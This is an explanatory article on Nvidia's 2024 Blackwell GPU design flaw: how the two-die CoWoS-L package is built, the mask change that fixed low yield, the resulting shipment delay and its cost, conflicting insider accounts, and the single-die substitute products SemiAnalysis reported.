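# Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell design flaw, mask change and shipment delay

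## How the Blackwell GPU is built and when it was due

Blackwell is the generation of data-center processors that Nvidia announced in March 2024. It succeeded Hopper, whose H100 and H200 chips companies were buying in large numbers to train and run AI models. In mid-2024 Nvidia found that Blackwell's yield, the share of manufactured chips or packages that work well enough to sell, was too low. Nvidia changed some of the chip's masks, the patterned plates used to print its layers, and volume shipments slipped from the second half of 2024 toward early 2025. Under its revised schedule, Nvidia would start ramping up production in the quarter that ended in late January 2025.

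Nvidia has confirmed the flaw, the low yield and the mask change, but it has not published the exact cause. Most of the technical detail comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to reporters and from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain. Their accounts focus on particular parts of the package, so this section describes those parts first.

### Two dies, one GPU

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The scanner that prints circuits onto the wafer can expose only a limited area at a time, and this sets a maximum die size, called the reticle limit. In *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, put the limit at 25.52 by 32.52 millimeters, or about 830 mm².

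Nvidia's data-center GPUs had been close to the maximum size of a single die for years. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article published on the day of the launch, lists the previous three at roughly 800 mm² or more each. Each of those generations could still gain transistors by moving to a finer manufacturing process. Blackwell stayed on the same 4-nanometer class of process as Hopper, which SemiAnalysis attributes to problems with TSMC's first 3-nanometer process. Nvidia therefore needed more silicon, and so a second die, to add transistors.

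NVIDIA (2024) described the B200 in its launch announcement as two dies, both at the reticle limit, with 208 billion transistors in total and a link that moves 10 terabytes per second between them. Software treats the pair as one GPU. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* takes the link figure to mean 5 terabytes per second in each direction, and adds that each die has four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The eight stacks hold up to 192 gigabytes. A B200 package therefore contains ten expensive components, all of which must work and stay connected.

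### From the die to the rack

Reports of the delay often used "Blackwell" for several different products. The table lists the number of silicon dies in each.

| Product | What it contains | Compute dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | One GPU in one package | 2 | 8 |
| GB200 | Two B200 GPUs and one Grace CPU, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor | 4 | 16 |
| HGX B200 | Eight B200 GPUs on a server board, for use with ordinary x86 processors | 16 | 64 |
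| GB200 NVL72 | 36 GB200 modules in one liquid-cooled rack | 144 | 576 |

Even the word "GPU" slides. Nvidia's launch announcement says of the whole NVL72 rack that it "acts as a single GPU".

The B100 has the same two-die design as the B200 but a lower power limit, 700 watts instead of 1,000, so that it could fit into servers built for the H100 with almost no changes. The NVL36x2 spreads the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 over two racks. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, estimated that an NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts, while air-cooled H100 racks typically draw no more than about 40. Few data centers could power and cool a rack like that, so SemiAnalysis expected most buyers to take the two-rack version, which draws about 66 kilowatts a rack, even though the pair uses some 10 kilowatts more in total and needs twice as many switch chips.

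A leaking coolant connector or a power shortage at the site can hold up a rack even when its GPUs work, while HGX servers continue to ship. But a flaw in the die or its package holds up everything in the table.

### Two kinds of interposer

The dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them, because ordinary circuit-board wiring is far too coarse for a link of 10 terabytes per second. TSMC calls its family of packages built this way CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. AnandTech noted at the launch that Nvidia had not said how it built the link. The same day, SemiAnalysis identified the package as CoWoS-L, a newer type than the CoWoS-S that TSMC had been making in volume.

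In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. According to Hu and colleagues, TSMC makes it much like a chip. It prints layers of fine copper wiring on a wafer, runs vertical connections through the silicon to carry power and signals to the underside, and builds in capacitors that steady the voltage. It then bonds the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on top, using solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometers apart. Finally, it cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the server.

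The interposer has to extend under every die and every memory stack, which makes it several times larger than the reticle limit, the largest area the scanner can print in one exposure. TSMC therefore prints neighboring fields with different masks and stitches the wiring together at the seams. Four masks yield an interposer of about 2,500 mm², or three times the reticle limit. According to Hu and colleagues, using more than four slows production badly and makes errors at the seams hard to control.

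A defect also wastes more silicon when the interposer is larger. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 28 interposers of this size, and fewer in practice because the wafer is round. A speck of dust that ruins one interposer therefore wastes at least a twenty-eighth of the wafer. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) identify the brittleness of silicon as the main obstacle, because the interposer is very thin and gets harder to handle as it gets larger.

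Sources differ on the practical size limit for an interposer made from a single slab of silicon. SemiAnalysis puts it at about 3.5 times the reticle limit, a size TSMC reached with AMD's rival MI300 accelerator. On its *CoWoS®* page, TSMC gives a maximum of 3.3 times, about 2,700 mm², for CoWoS-S and recommends its other versions for anything larger. The trade journal Chip Scale Review (2023) considered the yield loss too high even at three times. TSMC says its first CoWoS-L product entered volume production in 2024 at 3.5 times the reticle limit, roughly 2,900 mm², but does not name the customer. The product is very probably Blackwell, which SemiAnalysis calls the first high-volume design on CoWoS-L. If so, its interposer was at or just past the practical limit for a single slab of silicon.

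CoWoS-L replaces the slab with a composite:

1. TSMC builds vertical copper connections on a temporary carrier wafer.
2. It places small pieces of silicon, the bridge dies, among them. Each has already passed its tests.
3. It fills the gaps with molding compound, an organic material, and polishes the surface flat.
4. It adds a layer of comparatively coarse wiring on the front.
5. It bonds the compute dies and memory stacks on top and seals them in.
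6. It wires the back, adds larger solder bumps and mounts the module on its substrate.

Molding compound is less brittle than silicon and needs no stitching, but wiring on organic layers cannot be as fine. TSMC gives a minimum width of 2 micrometers for both the lines and the gaps on its all-organic interposer, CoWoS-R. The finer of the two bridge types that Hu and colleagues tested has lines and gaps of 0.8 micrometers. A single layer of that bridge can therefore fit 625 wires per millimeter of die edge, compared with 250 on CoWoS-R, and a bridge can have several layers. The bridge dies provide silicon's wiring density where neighboring dies connect, and the rest of the interposer uses the cheaper molding compound.

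SemiAnalysis stresses that the bridges between the two compute dies must be placed very accurately, because the 10-terabyte link runs through them.

TSMC had reason for confidence in the design. Hu and colleagues built a test package with three logic dies, eight memory stacks and more than ten bridges on an interposer of 43 by 58 millimeters. They cycled it 1,500 times between −40 and 125 °C and found no significant change in electrical resistance. They credited the molding compound with absorbing the stress caused when silicon and substrate expand by different amounts. SemiAnalysis later listed warping from this unequal expansion, along with a rumored redesign of the bridges, among its suspected causes of the 2024 trouble. The test results are compatible with those suspicions because the test measured whether a working package would keep working, while the 2024 trouble concerned how many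 packages worked when first made. The TSMC paper gives no figure for that.

### Why small error rates become large losses

If a package needs *n* placements, each placement succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the package, then the share of good packages is *pⁿ*.

The following figures are invented, since neither Nvidia nor TSMC has published real ones. If a package needs twelve placements and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, about 94% of packages are good. If each succeeds 97% of the time, the share falls to about 69%. A drop of two and a half percentage points at each step would therefore raise the scrap from a run of 1,000 packages from about 58 to about 306.

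When a failure is found matters as much as how often it happens. CoWoS-L is a "chip last" process, in which TSMC finishes most of the interposer before attaching the dies. If a test catches a misplaced bridge before the dies are attached, TSMC loses only the interposer. If the fault appears only after assembly, TSMC also loses two good compute dies and eight good memory stacks. In the invented example, 306 late failures would destroy 612 working compute dies and 2,448 working memory stacks.

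### Masks and respins

The foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, first forming the transistors in the surface of the wafer and then adding layers of metal wiring. The lower layers are fine and dense, while the upper ones are thicker, carry power and long-distance signals, and end in the bumps that join the die to the interposer. For each patterned layer, a scanner projects a mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch or fill the shapes the light defined. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks.

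If a fault lies only in the upper metal layers, the designers can keep the transistors and lower wiring as they are and order new masks for a few layers. They don't have to lay out the circuits again, and they repeat much less of the checking. The foundry can also use the new masks to finish any wafers that haven't yet reached the changed layers. A fault in the transistors can't be fixed this way, because everything above them has to change too.

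A respin, meaning a new manufacturing run with changed masks, takes months. Engineers must find the fault, design and check a fix, and wait for the new masks. The wafers then go through the factory, which takes about three months for this TSMC process, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Packaging and testing add more time. Half-finished wafers can shorten the wait for the first corrected chips, but their number is limited, so large volumes depend on wafers processed from the beginning.

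Bridge dies are separate pieces of silicon with their own masks. The change Nvidia confirmed was to the GPU's mask. Redesigning a bridge die would involve a different production line with its own lead time.

### The promised schedule

When Nvidia announced Blackwell on March 18, 2024, it promised products from its partners "later this year". TechRepublic's *NVIDIA GTC Keynote* gave the expected date as late 2024.

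In the results that NVIDIA (2024) published on May 22, chief executive Jensen Huang said that the Blackwell platform was "in full production". He told analysts on a call that day that shipments would begin in the second quarter, production would ramp up in the third, and the systems would reach data centers in the fourth. He also predicted "a lot of Blackwell revenue this year".

Quartz took these to be quarters of Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which began in late January 2024.

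| Quarter of fiscal 2025 | Calendar dates | Huang's plan in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First | January 29 to April 28, 2024 | |
| Second | April 29 to July 28, 2024 | First shipments |
| Third | July 29 to October 27, 2024 | Production ramp |
| Fourth | October 28, 2024 to January 26, 2025 | Arrival in data centers |

The difference between fiscal and calendar quarters hardly matters for the second quarter, but it does for the fourth, because almost four weeks of Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 fell in the next calendar year. In August, when Nvidia moved the ramp to the fourth quarter, Fortune (2024) wrote that the chips would ship in "the fourth quarter of the year" and judged this to be in line with the original promise of the second half of 2024. But Constellation Research's *Nvidia reports strong Q2, Hopper demand remains strong, Blackwell samples shipping* quotes the chief financial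 officer's commentary, which has the ramp beginning in the fourth quarter and continuing "into fiscal 2026", so she was clearly using the company's own calendar. A GPU that left the factory on January 20, 2025 would have met the August schedule but missed the March one. Huang's "this year" could likewise mean either 2024 or the twelve months to January 2025.

"Full production" is even vaguer, because it specifies neither volume nor yield, and a factory can run at full capacity while too many of its packages fail. The promise of second-quarter shipments is more informative. Production takes about three months, so wafers for a chip due by July 28 had to enter the factory by the end of April, or earlier to allow for packaging, with masks that Nvidia then believed were final. If new masks had arrived at the start of July, for example, wafers started from scratch would have been ready for packaging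 and testing around the beginning of October.

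## What Nvidia disclosed and what insiders told reporters

Unnamed insiders first revealed that Nvidia's schedule had slipped on August 2, 2024, almost four weeks before Nvidia confirmed any part of it. Nvidia is legally responsible for what it tells investors, and its executives said only a few short sentences. The insiders described a faulty part, the cause of the fault and a dispute, but outsiders cannot check how much of this the insiders knew firsthand.

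### The first reports

The technology news site The Information broke the story, reporting a delay of three months or more, with no big shipments until the first quarter of 2025. *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) traces the story to two people who help produce the chip and its server hardware. A Microsoft employee and one other person said that Nvidia had told Microsoft that week about a delay. According to SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia’s new Blackwell GPUs* (2024), the sources said the flaw had come to light "unusually late" in the production process.

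A user of the Motley Fool's investor forum copied several paragraphs of the article into a post, *Why the Blackwell delay?* According to these, TSMC engineers had found the flaw "in recent weeks", which suggests July, while preparing for mass production. The flaw lowered the yield. Nvidia was adjusting the design and would need a new test run before mass production could start. TSMC had cleared machines for the GB200 and would have to leave them idle until then. Server makers couldn't finalize their rack designs until they received a new chip sample.

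According to the same paragraphs, TSMC had planned to begin mass production in the third quarter and mass shipments in the fourth. It now expected to begin mass production in the fourth quarter, with servers shipping in volume in the following quarters if nothing else went wrong. Each stage had therefore slipped by at least one quarter, consistent with the reported delay of three months or more.

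The sources located the fault in a processor die that connects the two GPUs on a GB200. This fits poorly with the GB200's design, because its two GPUs sit in separate packages and the only other processor on the module is the Grace CPU, which The Information mentions separately. Each GPU, however, contains two linked dies. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirms, from a GPU taken out of an HGX B200 server, that TSMC's bridge technology joins them. A source who thought of each die as a GPU could have used almost the same words as The Information to describe a bridge die, or perhaps the part of a compute die that drives the link. The sources may well have meant the link inside one GPU, but this is an inference from their wording, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

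Bloomberg's account four days later was quite different. Wu and King (2024), in *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge*, cite people familiar with the matter who described two separate snags:

- Nvidia was reworking one version of the chip to suit data centers designed for the H100. The sources called this a relatively small segment of the market. The description matches the B100.
- A product combining a processor with a graphics chip, evidently the GB200, would not be available in large numbers as soon as hoped, because of problems with "supporting technology".

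Neither snag Bloomberg described was a low yield, although Wu and King credit The Information with reporting them first. A yield problem in the GPU would have held back both products, so Bloomberg's sources may have been describing how it affected each one. They may also have known of other problems. "Supporting technology" could mean almost anything from the package to the cooling.

Nvidia did not deny that Blackwell had a flaw, and it declined to comment on "rumors" or on what it had told customers. In a statement quoted by Business Day (2024), it said that Hopper demand was very strong, that broad sampling of Blackwell had started and that "production is on track to ramp in the second half".

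The statement's timing was literally consistent with both the calendar year and the fiscal year, since the fiscal fourth quarter, to which Nvidia moved the ramp later that month, overlaps the second half of each. "On track" is harder to defend, because Huang had put the ramp in the third quarter in May, and by the end of August Nvidia's forecast for that quarter included only samples of Blackwell. By giving the timing in half-years, the company could describe a schedule that had slipped by a quarter as unchanged.

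### Nvidia confirms a mask change

Nvidia confirmed part of the story on August 28. In commentary attached to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024), chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote, "We executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield." She expected Nvidia to ship "several billion dollars" of Blackwell products in the fourth quarter.

Nvidia "furnished" the commentary to the Securities and Exchange Commission rather than "filing" it, which exempts it from Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, a provision that lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents. But Nvidia also disclosed the mask change, the schedule and the revenue forecast in the quarterly report it filed, the 10-Q. In that report, Nvidia cited the mask change as an example of how product transitions can add costs.

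In its August commentary, Nvidia listed the mask change "improving production yield" among its forward-looking statements, meaning expectations that might not come true. In the November commentary quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*, Kress wrote that a successful mask change had "improved production yields". Nvidia had therefore made the fix by August and told investors by November that it had worked.

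On the August call, recorded in *NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2024), Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether there were also changes to "back end packaging or anything else". "The change to the mask is complete," Huang replied. "There were no functional changes necessary." He added that samples were going out in various system configurations, but he did not address packaging.

"No functional changes" means that the chip still did what Nvidia had designed it to do. This fits a fix confined to the metal wiring, though Huang did not name the layers. It leaves open whether Nvidia or TSMC also changed the bridge dies or some other part of the package. This matters because insiders described a connecting die, and if they meant the link inside one GPU, their description points to those parts.

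Huang also corrected his statement that Nvidia expected to "start production in Q4", telling the next questioner that he meant "shipping out". Production starts months before shipping, so if TSMC had started the wafers only at the end of October, almost no finished GPUs could have shipped before the quarter closed.

### What the low yield cost

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of what the problem cost. Its gross margin under US accounting rules (GAAP), the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell from 78.4% in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to 75.1% in the second. At the earlier margin, second-quarter revenue of $30.04 billion would have produced about $1 billion more gross profit.

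The flaw accounted for only part of that billion. Kress attributed the fall mainly to "inventory provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material" and a higher share of new products in data-center sales, without saying how much each contributed. An inventory provision is a charge a company takes when it doubts it can recover the cost of inventory it holds.

Nvidia said in its 10-Q that it took provisions of $908 million in the second quarter for inventory and excess purchase commitments, primarily because of low-yielding Blackwell material. In the table, the first-quarter provisions, releases and net effect come from subtracting second-quarter figures from Nvidia's half-year totals, so two of the three are approximate.

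| Fiscal 2025 | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $26.04 billion | $30.04 billion |
| GAAP gross margin | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| New provisions | about $0.4 billion | $908 million |
| Earlier provisions released | $114 million | $85 million |
| Net effect on gross margin | about −1.1 points | −2.7 points |

The flaw explains less of the missing billion than the full $908 million, because provisions had already lowered the first-quarter margin by about 1.1 points. Their effect grew by only about 1.6 points between the two quarters, roughly half of the 3.3-point fall. The newer product mix, and perhaps smaller factors, account for the rest.

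The $908 million is the better estimate of the cost of the bad material itself, though it is probably somewhat too high for the second quarter because Blackwell was the main but not the only reason for the provisions. It equals about 5% of that quarter's operating income of $18.6 billion. Nvidia had taken charges of this relative size before Blackwell. A year earlier, net provisions had reduced its second-quarter margin by 3.6 percentage points.

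The provisions do not include the engineers' time or the profit on sales that Nvidia had to postpone. Total revenue does not show the postponed sales either, because Hopper sales kept growing. Nvidia forecast in August that Hopper shipments would increase in the second half of the fiscal year, and its total revenue rose in every quarter of the delay.

### The dispute over blame

On October 16, Qianer Liu of The Information published a second insider account, *Nvidia and TSMC's Lucrative AI Alliance Shows Signs of Stress*. Two people with direct knowledge of the problem told Liu that Nvidia's engineers had tested Blackwell in the weeks after the March launch and found that it failed in the high-voltage environments common in data centers. "Finger-pointing" between Nvidia and TSMC followed.

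This does not match the site's August report, which said that TSMC engineers had found the flaw in the preceding weeks and that the symptom was a low yield. The October report said that Nvidia engineers had found it in the spring and that the symptom was failures at high voltage.

Both versions could be true. Nvidia could have seen failures in early samples in the spring, and TSMC could have found in July how many chips they affected, as it prepared for volume production. A chip that fails only at higher voltages is rejected if the manufacturer tests at those voltages, so an electrical weakness can show up as a low yield. "High-voltage" is a loose description, because the circuits in a chip like this run at around one volt, after converters on the board step the supply down. The sources may have meant failures near the top of the chip's operating range. These explanations are unconfirmed,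 and one set of sources may have been wrong about the date.

Huang told investors on May 22, nine weeks after the launch, that Blackwell was in full production. If the October account is right, Nvidia's engineers had probably seen the failures by then, but that would not mean that Huang knew about them or that the engineers already expected them to delay the product. Nvidia's financial accounts don't settle the matter. The company took about $0.4 billion of provisions in the quarter that ended on April 28, and it said Blackwell was the primary reason for the half-year total. That statement could be true even if none of the first-quarter charge was related to Blackwell.

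Huang responded in Copenhagen on October 23. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*, citing Reuters, quotes him as saying, "We had a design flaw in Blackwell." He said the chip was functional but the flaw "caused the yield to be low", and he called it "100% Nvidia's fault". TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with help from TSMC* reports that he credited TSMC with helping to fix it. He also denied any tension between the companies and dismissed the reports of it as "fake news", a phrase PC Gamer used in its headline, *Cutting through the 'fake news'*.

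Huang's account of the flaw deserves more weight than his account of Nvidia's relationship with TSMC. A chief executive gains little by falsely taking the blame for a defect, and Nvidia fixed this one by changing its masks. If TSMC's process had been at fault, TSMC would probably have changed its process instead. But Huang had good reason to be gracious about TSMC, which makes the chips that earn Nvidia most of its money. His denial also does not rule out the insiders' claim, because staff at the two companies could have blamed each other in the spring and agreed on the cause by October.

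### Fourth-quarter revenue and the length of the delay

On the November call, Nvidia said that Blackwell was "in full production", the phrase Huang had used in May, and that the company had shipped 13,000 GPU samples in the third quarter. Those would fill about 180 NVL72 racks, which is a lot for samples but not for the quarter in which Huang had originally expected production to ramp up. According to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia feeds Wall Street's craving for Blackwell numbers*, Kress also said the company was on track to exceed its earlier estimate of Blackwell revenue.

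In August, after the delay, Nvidia forecast several billion dollars in Blackwell revenue for the fourth quarter. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held on February 26, Kress reports $11 billion, which she says exceeded the company's expectations, and calls it the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* gives total revenue for the quarter as $39.3 billion, so Blackwell supplied about 28% of it. The forecast was too vague to calculate how far Nvidia beat it. The result shows a faster recovery than Nvidia had expected in August, but not that the company made up the sales it had hoped for in May.

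Nvidia almost certainly earned a substantial part of the $11 billion before the new year, although insiders had predicted no big shipments before 2025. Only 26 days of the quarter fell in January. If Nvidia had earned all its Blackwell revenue in those days, it would have averaged about $420 million a day, more than the $390 million a day that its whole data-center business averaged over the quarter.

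The prediction may still have been right about finished servers. Nvidia explains in its 10-Q that cloud providers often buy through server makers and system integrators. Nvidia can therefore book a sale well before a working rack reaches the company that will use it.

Huang said on the February call that the "hiccup" had "probably cost us a couple of months" and that Nvidia had fully recovered. He didn't say which milestone he was measuring from. Nvidia's published schedules don't narrow down the length of the delay much, because moving a ramp from one quarter to the next could mean a few weeks or nearly six months. The Information's forecast of three months or more was longer, but it was made before anyone knew how well the new masks would work.

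### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

On August 2 The Information's sources described a design flaw, a low yield, a design change and a later production ramp. Nvidia had confirmed all but the flaw by the end of August, and Huang conceded that in October. This record makes the sources somewhat more credible on points Nvidia has never addressed, such as the idle machines at TSMC. But they may be less reliable on technical details, since someone who helps build servers can know exactly when the chips will arrive and have only a second-hand idea of which circuit failed.

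The accounts are weakest on where the fault was. Nvidia has said that it changed the GPU's mask, but it has not identified a particular layer or circuit. The August sources blamed a connecting die that does not exist as described, and the October sources described a symptom. A weakness where a compute die meets the link to its neighbor would fit all three accounts. A fault elsewhere in the compute die would also fit if the August sources had garbled what they heard. A fault only in a bridge die would not fit, because changing the GPU's mask could not have fixed it.

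## SemiAnalysis's account of the cause and the substitute products

On August 4, 2024, SemiAnalysis published the most specific public explanation of the flaw, 24 days before Nvidia confirmed the mask change. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Patel and colleagues identified the parts of the package that they thought had gone wrong and described a simpler GPU and a new rack that Nvidia was preparing as substitutes.

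SemiAnalysis sells models of how many chips, boards and components each company in the supply chain will make. Its article names no sources and mixes statements of fact, claims it calls rumors, and its own estimates. Its analysis of how individual suppliers would fare is behind a paywall. The firm says its model showed the effect on Nvidia's volumes on July 22, eleven days before The Information's story, but only subscribers could check that.

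### The suspected causes

SemiAnalysis states as fact that the core problem came from Nvidia's design and that packaging problems limited supply. It also lists overheating, leaking coolant connectors and power-delivery faults in the GB200 racks, but considers most of these minor and does not attribute the cut in volume to them.

SemiAnalysis suspects uneven thermal expansion as one cause. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. If both warm by 200 °C, roughly what it takes to melt solder, a 50-millimeter length of silicon grows by 30 micrometers and the same length of substrate by 150. The parts are joined while hot and then shrink by different amounts, so the package bends as it cools. Bending can pull some of the solder bumps out of contact.

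Blackwell's CoWoS-L package uses an interposer made of silicon and organic parts that expand at different rates when heated, whereas a solid silicon interposer expands at the same rate as the dies on top of it. Patel and colleagues write that this mismatch can cause warping, but they give no measurements from a Blackwell package. TSMC's own tests had suggested that the molding compound absorbs much of the stress. Warping is a plausible cause of Blackwell's problem, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

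SemiAnalysis also points to the precise placement the bridges need. Each compute die must meet bumps above both the bridge and the surrounding material at the same time. If a bridge has shifted or tilted, some wires in the link between the dies may not connect. Warping would make this alignment harder.

SemiAnalysis also reports rumors that the bridge dies needed a redesign and that Nvidia was redesigning the GPU's top few metal layers and "bump out", the layout of the bumps that connect the GPU to the interposer. The article then says that "this is a primary cause of the multi-month delay", but it is unclear whether "this" refers to both redesigns or only the GPU's.

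Nvidia later confirmed a mask change, and Huang said that no functional changes were necessary. Both fit the rumor about the metal layers well, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The Information had already reported that Nvidia was adjusting the design, and the upper metal layers are a natural guess since they are the quickest to change.

Neither Nvidia nor TSMC has confirmed a redesign of the bridges. The two rumors may be connected. If Nvidia moved any of the bumps where the GPU meets a bridge, TSMC would have needed new bridges to match. If Nvidia only rerouted wiring inside the GPU or moved bumps elsewhere, the old bridges would still have fit.

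Later articles do little to settle this. In January 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* reported that Nvidia had fixed the flaw by redesigning the top metal layers and "bumping out the Blackwell GPU silicon". That phrase looks like a misreading of SemiAnalysis's "bump out", so the article is probably repeating the same rumor rather than providing a second source. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) attributed Blackwell's multiple delays to "silicon, packaging, and backplane issues", meaning problems with the chip, its package and the copper cables that link the GPUs in a rack.

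### The shortage of packaging lines

Blackwell would have been scarce even without the design flaw. TSMC had spent two years building lines for CoWoS-S, the older packaging type, and Nvidia took the largest share of their output. But Nvidia was moving quickly to CoWoS-L. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC was building a new CoWoS-L plant, AP6, and converting CoWoS-S lines at an existing plant, AP3. Without the conversion, the old lines would have been underused and CoWoS-L capacity would have grown even more slowly. Converting lines makes output rise unevenly, however, because capacity arrives in batches.

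SemiAnalysis therefore expected the delay to reduce shipment volumes more than it would push back the first shipments. A few working production lines can supply the first customers, but high-volume production needs many lines, all with good yields.

SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's target at more than a million chips a quarter. If Blackwell's interposer measures about 2,900 mm², at most 24 fit on a wafer. A million packages a quarter would then take about 14,000 wafers a month if every package worked, or about 20,000 if only 70% did (a yield assumed here for illustration). In April 2024, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, had forecast that TSMC's capacity for all types of CoWoS would reach nearly 40,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. Nvidia's target would have needed at least a third of that capacity, all of it on the newer type of line.

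In the same forecast, which I-Connect007 published, TrendForce expected no significant volumes of the GB200 or B100 until the fourth quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025. No one had publicly reported a flaw by then, so some of the gap between Huang's plan and what followed may be because the plan was optimistic.

The packaging shortage also outlasted the mask fix. In January 2025, Reuters reported in *Nvidia CEO says its advanced packaging technology needs are changing* that packaging was still a bottleneck, even though Huang put total capacity at "probably four times" what it had been less than two years earlier. The Taipei Times (2025) quoted Huang that month as saying that Nvidia would use "largely CoWoS-L" for Blackwell and convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. This confirmed the shift SemiAnalysis had described, though not its account of individual plants.

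Yield may also have still been a problem. TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) relays a Taiwanese press report that the B200's yield fell short of TSMC's internal standards and that TSMC planned to compensate by adding capacity. If so, the new masks had improved the yield, but not to the level TSMC wanted.

### A Blackwell GPU with one die

SemiAnalysis described a substitute, the B200A, that avoids the hardest part of the package by having only one compute die. Nvidia would build it from a new die called the B102, which would also go into a GPU for China called the B20. The original Blackwell die would have been a poor choice because the link to a second die takes up much of its edge.

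| | H200 | B200A, as reported | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 141 GB | up to 144 GB | up to 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | up to 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Power limit | 700 W | 700 or 1,000 W | 1,000 W |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-S or similar | CoWoS-L |

With one die and four memory stacks, the B200A needs roughly half the interposer area of a B200, well within the limits of a single piece of silicon. It also needs no bridge between compute dies, because it has only one. TSMC could package it on its established lines, and Patel and colleagues add that Amkor, ASE's subsidiary SPIL and Samsung could too. Nvidia could then save its scarce CoWoS-L capacity for the GB200.

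The B200A would have been slower than the B200, with half the compute silicon in each package. It would also have had four memory stacks instead of eight, and therefore half the memory bandwidth. Each stack would have held twelve memory chips instead of eight, which would have made up some of the lost capacity. Its memory bandwidth would have been lower than that of the H200, the chip it was meant to succeed. Bandwidth often limits how fast a GPU can generate text with a large language model, so the B200A might have been a poor upgrade for some customers.

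Three days after SemiAnalysis's article, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s New B200A Targets OEM Customers* (2024) described the chip similarly and also linked it to difficulties with CoWoS-L. The two firms disagreed about its purpose. SemiAnalysis expected the B200A to replace the B100 and B200 on Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX boards, which it said were "effectively now being cancelled outside of some initial lower volumes". TrendForce disputed the rumored cancellation of the B100. It expected large cloud companies to get the B100 and B200 in the second half of 2024, and server makers to get the B200A for other business customers after the first half of 2025.

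### The air-cooled racks

Nvidia's other planned substitute was the GB200A NVL36, a rack of 36 single-die GPUs for data centers that couldn't supply the power or liquid cooling an NVL72 needs. Patel and colleagues thought it would suit most smaller AI cloud companies, which would otherwise wait behind larger buyers for liquid-cooled racks.

The rack has nine compute trays, each with one Grace CPU and four 700-watt GPUs. Nine more trays, each with one switch chip, connect all 36 GPUs. Every GPU can exchange data with the others as fast as in an NVL72, but has half the bandwidth to the network outside the rack. The four GPUs in a tray also share one CPU instead of two. They reach it through a network card's built-in switch, because the direct link used in the GB200 would provide too little bandwidth per GPU if four GPUs shared it.

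SemiAnalysis estimated that the rack would draw about 40 kilowatts, or around 4 kilowatts per compute tray. Air can remove that much heat, but the trays are only two rack units (about 9 centimeters) high, so they would need wide heatsinks and powerful fans. The heatsink for the H100, which also draws 700 watts, is designed for a server twice as tall.

The fans would use an estimated 15 to 17% of each rack's power, or 6 to 7 kilowatts, compared with 6 to 8% in an air-cooled H100 server. SemiAnalysis warned that even this might not work and that Nvidia might have to use taller trays or fewer GPUs.

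Nvidia had also tried a version with 64 GPUs, the NVL64. Nvidia designed it for 60 kilowatts, but SemiAnalysis calculated at least 70 and called cooling that with air alone "insane". Each switch tray would have had to shed nearly 1,500 watts while thick bundles of cable blocked the airflow. SemiAnalysis wrote in the section heading that Nvidia had cancelled the NVL64, but in the text it said only that it believed the product was not feasible and would not ship.

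SemiAnalysis also objected to the number 64. A single failed GPU could take a whole rack out of service for a long time, so Nvidia recommends keeping at least one compute tray of four GPUs as a spare.

| Rack | GPUs | Spare trays | GPUs left for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2 | 64 |
| GB200A NVL64 | 64 | 1 | 60 |
| GB200A NVL36 | 36 | 1 | 32 |

Operators usually divide a large model among groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 GPUs. Both 64 and 32 divide evenly into groups of any of these sizes, but 60 does not divide evenly by 8 or 16. With groups of 16, an NVL64 could use only 48 of its GPUs, or 75%. With groups of eight it could use 56, or 87.5%, which is close to the 89% of the other two racks. Heat was probably a better reason to reject the NVL64 than these unused GPUs.

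### What became of the substitutes

The B200A seems never to have reached customers. By October 2024, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Renames Blackwell Ultra to B300 Series* (2024), Nvidia had shifted during the design stage from the B200A to the B300A, a later single-die chip. TrendForce took this as a sign that demand for cut-down GPUs was weaker than expected.

Nvidia had planned improved "Ultra" versions of its Blackwell products. It renamed the B200A Ultra the B300A and the GB200A Ultra the GB300A, and dropped the ordinary B200A from the plan.

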